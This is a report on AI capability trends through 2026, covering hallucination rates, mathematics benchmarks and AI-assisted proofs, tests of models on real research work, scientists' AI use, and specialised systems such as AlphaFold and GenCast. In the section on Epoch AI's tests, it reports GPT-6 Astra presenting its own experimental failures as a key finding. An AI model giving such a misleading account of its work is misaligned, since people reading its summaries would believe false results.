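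The rates still varied widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

More capable models do not always guess less. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Google's newer models guessed far less than Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier, so developers can evidently change this behaviour greatly.

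HLE also requires models to state how confident they are in each answer. The typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 83 percentage points for o1 and 50 for GPT-5. GPT-5's stated confidence was therefore more reliable than o1's, but still a poor guide to whether its answers were right.

A difference in how often models guess can matter as much as a large difference in accuracy. If two models each answered half of a set of questions correctly, the one with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of guessing would give wrong answers to about 30% of the whole set, while the one with Gemini 4 Argon's rate would do so for only 2%.

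## Mathematics: from school problems to open conjectures

In 2021, the best language model could solve about half of a set of primary-school word problems, and only when a second model chose among its attempts. Five years later, AI models proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, and a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Larger pretraining runs account for much of the early rise in mathematics scores, and reasoning models account for most of the jump that began in late 2024. Models first scored well on contests with numerical answers, then learned to write sound proofs, and later produced important research results.

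### Word problems and written working

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 word problems that need two to eight steps of arithmetic and have a single number as the answer. After fine-tuning on 7,500 of the problems, GPT-3 solved about a third of the rest. OpenAI raised this to 55% by having the model write many solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick the best one.

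Google researchers found a simpler improvement. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods of prompting PaLM. Both gave the model a few solved examples, but one method also showed the steps in each solution, which led the model to write out its own steps.

| PaLM version | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with working |
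|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5% | 4% |
| 62 billion parameters | 10% | 30% |
| 540 billion parameters | 18% | 57% |

The three versions were trained on about the same amount of text, so the largest used nearly 70 times as much training compute as the smallest. The extra compute raised the score by 13 points when the model answered directly and by 53 points when it wrote out its steps. Writing out steps did not help the smallest model, because its working was fluent but illogical. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, which left later models little room to improve.

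MATH is a set of school competition problems with short answers, such as a fraction or an algebraic expression. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on it. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022 with 540 billion parameters, far fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a model would need to reach even 40%. Minerva was PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It made many attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 60% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1.

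### What an integer answer can show

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The following problem has the same form but is easier than most AIME problems.

> A row has 12 seats. In how many ways can someone choose which seats to fill, possibly none, so that no two filled seats are next to each other?

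If the last of the 12 seats is empty, the other 11 can follow any valid pattern. If it is full, the seat beside it must be empty, and the remaining 10 can follow any valid pattern. The count for 12 seats is therefore the count for 11 plus the count for 10. One seat allows 2 patterns and two seats allow 3, so the counts run 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on up to 377 for 12 seats.

A blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice test with four options. But a solver could earn full marks by listing the patterns for up to four seats, noticing that the counts 2, 3, 5 and 8 are Fibonacci numbers, and continuing the sequence to 377 without knowing why the counts follow it.

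The same habit of extending a pattern from small cases fails on other problems. One example is counting the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it and no three lines cross at one place. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Continued doubling would give 512 regions for ten points, but the true number is 256. Checking an integer answer therefore detects a guessed pattern only when the pattern gives the wrong number.

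### Four models on the same exam

OpenAI published AIME 2024 scores for four models whose pretraining loss is also known.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AIME 2024 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 9% | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 37% | no |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 74% | yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 92% | yes |

GPT-4.5 scored 37% on the 2024 AIME, 27 points higher than GPT-4o, and most of that gain probably came from its larger pretraining run. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the two AIME papers that year had only 30 questions between them. A score of 37% is 11 correct answers, with a standard error of about nine points.

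The gain from reasoning was larger. o1 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but after reinforcement learning it scored 65 points higher on AIME. The reinforcement learning probably added little to o1's total training compute, but o1 also used far more inference compute than GPT-4o. OpenAI found that o1's AIME score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute and with the logarithm of inference compute. When o1 tried each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 83%.

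Memorised answers explain little of this. o3 scored 89% on the 2025 exam, which students sat after the model's training text ends.

### Proofs at the olympiads

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires written proofs, with seven points for each of six problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the March 2025 problems soon after their release, and experienced human judges marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24% of the points. Every other model got less than 5%, including o3-mini, which had solved 87% of the AIME 2024 problems. The models often dismissed the crucial step as obvious or generalised from small cases. A model can make these mistakes and still reach the correct integer answer, which is all the AIME requires.

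Four months later, models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which also requires proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools. Three former IMO medallists marked its proofs. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model with no special training for the olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score from the competition's official markers. Both systems solved five of the six problems, and no AI entrant solved the hardest one, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

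Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal in 2025 below 20%. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had said that training on proofs seemed to require far more human marking than anyone could pay for. OpenAI's result suggests that reinforcement learning on other material had also improved its model's proofs, though the company did not explain how.

### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

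Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, so models could not have read the solutions online. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to ones that would take a specialist days. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, began with 50 research-level problems by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check.

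At first, leading models solved less than 2% of the original problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the version released the following April. OpenAI had probably used a stronger version or allowed more inference compute. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also funded the benchmark, and this funding became public only after the record score.

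Epoch AI asked for FrontierMath problems that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. This rules out blind guessing, but an expert can often find the answer by computing small cases or trusting an unproved formula. In 2025, Epoch AI had 14 mathematicians read 29 of o3-mini's attempts, and they found that the model relied heavily on such informed guesses. A FrontierMath score is therefore better evidence that a model can find difficult answers than that it can prove them correct.

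Epoch AI also corrected faulty problems in the benchmark and published a revised Tier 4.

The best Tier 4 score was about 5%, or two or three problems, in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% in January 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version that September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A score of 97.6% would fit one failure among 41 or 42 problems, which suggests that Epoch AI removed several faulty ones.

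Pretraining and reasoning both improved during those 14 months, and the Tier 4 scores can't show how much each contributed.

### The first important research results

According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt still judged the models to be at about "the level of a contest problem" in January 2026. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart in a set of points on a plane. Erdős thought that a type of square grid gave close to the most pairs possible.

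The model found arrangements with about 1% more pairs for every doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Its method came from algebraic number theory, which few people would have applied to a problem about points on a sheet of paper. Thomas Bloom, one of nine outside mathematicians who checked and shortened the proof, thought that to find it a person would have needed to doubt Erdős, spend a long time on a disproof and know a specialised branch of number theory, and few people met all three conditions.

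OpenAI followed this in August with ten results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result extended work on quantum games that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student (Yuen, 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

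### Three conjectures of autumn 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for the first unknown and following the rules to the rest. Khot conjectured that when the best solution obeys only, say, 99% of the rules, finding one that obeys even 1% is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

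OpenAI released its proof on 6 October. A method from the 1990s divides a network into two groups and guarantees at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

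The VP ≠ VNP conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A 13-by-13 grid produces more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Shortcuts make the determinant quick to compute even for large grids, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no similar shortcut exists for the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI released independently produced proofs on 23 November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

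The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is exactly ½. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. It also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis for related functions.

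### What a Lean check establishes

All three results have proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof consists of definitions and logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, even one a mathematician might find obvious.

Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 of its files passed the kernel and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. A fault in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, so the Lean community also ran other checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports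 that two of these have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

The more likely danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement, as a commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) pointed out. If a theorem begins with a condition that no number satisfies, it is trivially true and worthless. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had written the statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. The statement is that if zeta is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

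For a new theorem, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. This doesn't require following the proof, so it takes far less work than checking millions of lines.

Lean doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University accepted the computer check of the Riemann hypothesis proof but said he did not yet understand the proof, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics either. Some of the code was unnecessary, since others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports.

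### What people contributed

Alpöge contributed most to the Riemann proof near the start. He had studied number theory for years and told an interviewer after university that he dreamed of solving this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In his account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real one. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end.

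They worked for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's own timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, which also included a weaker form of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof, while Alpöge and Claude's seemed at first glance to use quite different ones. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had meanwhile written a 940-page draft proof, but it still had gaps.

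People contributed much less to the work on the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI gave one internal model about 4,000 problems, using mostly the same prompt for each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem fully even if it was open. Anthropic credits its VP ≠ VNP paper to an internal Claude model and released the paper before any mathematician had checked the argument.

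All of this work depended on mathematics that people had already developed, including the formal definitions in Mathlib, which volunteers spent years writing. Models now also do much of this formalization. In September, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own.

### What the proofs cost in compute

The companies have said little about compute. For the ten results of August, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. The total was therefore between $2,000 and $20,000, which is low on either reading. It excludes the cost of the problems that OpenAI tried without success.

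ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that each October result took, on average, about three hours of the computing power behind ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. If the failed attempts took as long, all 4,000 attempts would have needed about 12,000 hours. No comparable figure is public for the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP.

Neither company has disclosed the training compute of the models involved, and Kaplan's figure for most of the Claude models released in 2026 does not cover internal versions. The best evidence that pretraining mattered is Pachocki's report of a link between lower loss and groundbreaking mathematics. Reinforcement learning expanded over the same period, so this link can't establish that lower loss was the main cause.

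### Competition scores as a guide to research ability

AIME scores were a poor guide even to results in other competitions, as o3-mini's performance on the USAMO showed. Proof contests were a better guide, but the unit-distance result still came ten months after the first IMO gold medals. Strength in one field also did little to predict the next advance. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt thought models were doing better in optimisation than in number theory, partly because optimisation ideas are easier to test by writing code. The Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory, was resolved the same year.

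Contest problems are known to have solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, whereas someone working on an open problem doesn't know whether the conjecture is true or whether existing methods are enough to settle it. Research also involves choosing which problems are worth the effort, and people largely made that choice for the best-known results of 2026.

Looking only at successful proofs also makes a model seem more reliable than it is. OpenAI's October release grouped 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one of the 4,000 problems on the list, the model solved about one in eleven. Only weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all of Tier 4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the October model, because its problems had defeated specialists and it usually received a single prompt. But each Tier 4 problem's author already knew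 the answer, so a near-perfect score could not show how often a model would solve problems whose answers nobody knew.

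## What the gains amount to in research and engineering work

Outside pure mathematics, AI models now do many parts of research and engineering well, but they rarely finish a whole piece of work to a professional standard. Scientists use them widely, but there is little controlled evidence of how much this adds to scientific output. Some of the largest gains in science came from specialised systems trained with about as much compute as GPT-2. Laboratory work and clinical trials still take up most of the time in medical research.

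### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The models had to gather background information and use software, as an employee would. Epoch AI marked each output by hand against the requirements it sets for its staff. The score is the share of requirements met, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

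Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts every task as failed, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each output if an employee had submitted it. A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, since the requirements it met may have been the easy ones and somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes.

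Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the summary would have believed a false result. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into one chart, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from.

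*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check themselves would not have solved the problem.

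These few tasks come from one organisation, and the way they were selected makes the result look slightly worse than it is. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

AI systems also score low on tests of other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects, including computer-aided design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On GDPx, a set of expert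 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and materials science, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is almost good enough. Every model in Epoch AI's November test would have scored zero under that rule. The same work can therefore score 82% under one rule and 0% under another, and the lower score is more relevant to a client who wants to delegate a whole project.

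### Choosing experiments

A test published in October 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts.

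That efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At this rate, the best model ten months earlier would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

The results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. In *TasteVal*, the coding agent ran the experiments, the step where GPT-6 Astra went wrong in Epoch AI's test. There, the models had to do the whole job and got no credit for doing one part of it faster than a person. Comparing efficiency also requires a measure of how good each result is. AI research often has one, such as a model's loss or its score on a test, but a short research article does not, so its writer must judge which findings matter.

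*benchmarking real work*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models are much better at tasks where they can tell for themselves whether they are making progress. Such tasks are common in benchmarks, so benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do on other tasks.

Models do less well at judging research ideas that no one has tried. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points, so the model did only slightly better than chance. The LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* also distinguishes research with clear measures of success from research that is hard to verify.

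This weakness may come partly from a lack of suitable training data. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had 11 frontier models sort management research pitches into four levels of quality, and the models barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' decisions about which papers to publish did better than both the frontier models and human experts. But journal decisions are an imperfect record of quality, and a model trained on them could learn editors' passing preferences as well as their judgement.

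OpenAI's staff see a similar division of labour. They told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had made important suggestions. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

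### Reliability and the cost of checking

An unreliable agent can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failure from scratch, the expected time with the agent is:

expected time = c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time only if c is less than p × T. OpenAI's success rates for its own agents vary widely by type of work, so this limit does too. The table shows the limit for a task that would take a person three hours.

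| Type of task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 52 minutes |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% | 45 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, which can be optimistic, as the false finding in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the agents, which is no longer trivial. At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth of users each used about $23,000 or more.

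In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's members, or 30% of its compute, for three months to keep the agents. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first productivity trial did.

More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. This multiplies the work produced without adding time to check it. Organisations may therefore not benefit much until they reorganise their work to make it easier to check, for example by writing automatic tests or dividing projects into parts that an expert can inspect quickly.

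### How many scientists use AI

Language models have spread through science very quickly, but estimates of how many researchers use them depend on the method of counting.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Biology preprints that acknowledge using language models | 17% |
| Biomedical papers with an excess of words that language models favour, end of 2025 | 89% |
| Papers since 2023 that declare the use of AI writing tools | 0.1% |

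The 17% comes from Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Epoch AI, October 2026). The share of preprints (papers posted before peer review) that acknowledged language models was almost as high as the share that acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Language models were hardly present in biology before late 2022.

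Acknowledgements greatly understate use. The 89% figure comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026), which estimated use from changes in word frequencies. Paragraphs in discussion sections were about twice as likely to show signs of LLM use as those in methods sections (68% against 32%). The lowest figure comes from researchers at Peking University, who found only 76 declarations of AI use in more than 75,000 papers, although 70% of the journals had clear rules on the matter. They suggested that authors fear the stigma, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

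None of these figures measures added output. A biologist counts as a user whether a model polishes the English in a finished paper or chooses the experiment. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record of the choices that AI shaped, which would at least separate these cases.

72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026) reports Nature's estimate that the most popular servers will receive over 900,000 preprints in 2026, 25% more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022. The total includes some duplicates, and preprints were already becoming more popular, so only part of the growth can be due to AI.

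Kusumegi (2025) looked for AI's contribution in preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, including 1.2 million from arXiv and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology. Researchers whose writing began to show signs of language model use went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable researchers, and over 50% more on bioRxiv. But researchers chose when to start using the tools, and they may have done so just when they had more results to write up, which would produce the same pattern.

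More papers also do not necessarily mean more discoveries. If a model halves the time it takes to write a paper, a laboratory can split the same findings across more papers. Kusumegi found that polished, complex language had become an unreliable sign of a good paper, so editors and reviewers have to judge more papers with less evidence of their quality.

### Controlled studies

Trials that assign AI at random can avoid these problems, but few have involved scientists. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the best-known result, that AI had helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. But in May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

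Two 2026 studies of beginners in biology suggest that the benefit depends heavily on whether the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Calvin Zhang and colleagues, found that beginners who could use language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* made a similar comparison in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without language models on a series of standard procedures. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual procedures, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. A modest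 benefit is therefore quite possible, and newer models may help more. But the large advantage found on computer-based tasks did not appear in laboratory work.

Experts may gain more because they already have the practical skills. Anthropic gave specialists 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Of 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with an earlier model.

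These are opinions, since no group did the task without AI. The graders also rated the plans poorly for feasibility, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. Participants also had significant problems with the software around the model, a common obstacle that benchmark scores don't measure.

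### AlphaFold and GenCast

AlphaFold had a larger effect on biology than any language model by 2025, and it took very little compute to train. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that attempts to predict shapes by computer had only limited success before AlphaFold.

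In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with a typical error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, in a blind test on proteins whose shapes other researchers had found but not yet published. The next-best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

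Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report training it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or 64 chips, for about 11 days. Each chip performs at most 123 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation:

64 × 1.23 × 10^14 × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP

GenCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, needed about the same. It produces a set of possible forecasts for the next 15 days, so forecasters can see how likely a storm or heatwave is. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) compared it with the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. One chip generates a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes, while the conventional system takes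 hours on a supercomputer.

Google DeepMind trained GenCast on 32 TPU v5 chips for five days. The TPU v5 comes in two versions, with peak speeds of 197 and 459 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used between 1.1 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, depending on the version. A single H100 could do that much arithmetic in one to two and a half months.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-2 | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
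|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3.0 × 10^21 | 1.6 | 170,000 |
| GenCast | 1.1 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 200,000 to 460,000 |

The growth in training compute since GPT-2 therefore contributed almost nothing directly to either system's final training run. Those runs could be small because each system does one job. AlphaFold learned only how a protein's sequence relates to its shape, whereas a language model has to learn law, French and programming as well as biology.

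Both systems depended instead on data that had taken decades to gather. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories worldwide had determined by experiment and placed in a public archive. Replacing them would cost about $17 billion, based on the $100,000 per structure that the archive's operators have used. Renting the chips for AlphaFold's final run would have cost about $34,000 at Google's list price of $2 per chip-hour. GenCast learned from about 40 years of global weather records, which meteorologists had reconstructed by combining observations with physical simulations.

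Few scientific fields have anything comparable. Results of failed experiments often stay in notebooks, and laboratories measure the same thing in different ways. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively lightweight model can achieve a great deal where good specialist data exist. Its example is a set of genomes that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed with AI. The researchers had to build and test about 300 designs to find 16 that produced working viruses that killed bacteria.

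General and specialised AI models largely complement each other. General models wrote the mathematical proofs of 2026, for which a narrow system or a large specialist dataset would not have been enough. They can also write the code for a specialised model or decide when to use one. But the compute used to train the best chatbot is a poor guide to how much AI is contributing to a particular science.

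### Rentosertib and the length of drug development

In drug development, speeding up the early stages can do little to shorten the whole process. In those stages, according to Hindustan Times, researchers identify a target in the body, choose the right type of drug and design a molecule. The drug then has to pass tests in cells and animals and usually three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 checks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in many more patients.

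Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised AI systems to find the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, finishing by early 2021. Conventional programmes often take three or four years to reach that point.

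The Phase 2 trial treated 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals were wide (11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo) and the trial was mainly meant to test safety.

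On 9 September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in what it called the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The whole process would then have taken 10 or 11 years, of which AI-assisted discovery took only a year and a half.

A standard formula, Amdahl's law, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a process:

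overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the part's share of the original time, and s is the factor by which that part has sped up. If discovery without AI would have taken four years and everything afterwards nine, f is 0.31. Cutting discovery to a year and a half makes s about 2.7, and the whole process becomes 1.24 times as fast. If discovery took no time at all, the whole process would still be only 1.44 times as fast.

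Better models can't remove most of the remaining nine years. They could help write applications to regulators or find suitable patients, and robotic laboratories can run some early experiments day and night. But lung function in this disease declines over months, so a trial must follow patients long enough to see a difference. Rare side effects also appear only when many people take a drug.

AI could achieve more by reducing the number of drugs that fail. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, from the American industry group BIO, found that 52% of drugs passed Phase 1, 29% passed Phase 2 and 58% passed Phase 3, and that regulators then approved 91% of those that remained. At these rates, about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. If better choices of target raised the Phase 2 rate from 29% to 40%, that share would rise to 11%, and companies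 would get over a third more drugs from the same number of Phase 1 trials without making any trial shorter.

It is too early to tell from rentosertib whether AI improves these odds. At BIO's average rates, a drug entering Phase 3 has about an even chance of approval, and drug trials for this disease have a discouraging record. Pamrevlumab, a drug discovered without generative AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial with 103 patients but then failed in a Phase 3 trial with 356.

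## How forecasters extend the trend to future scientific work

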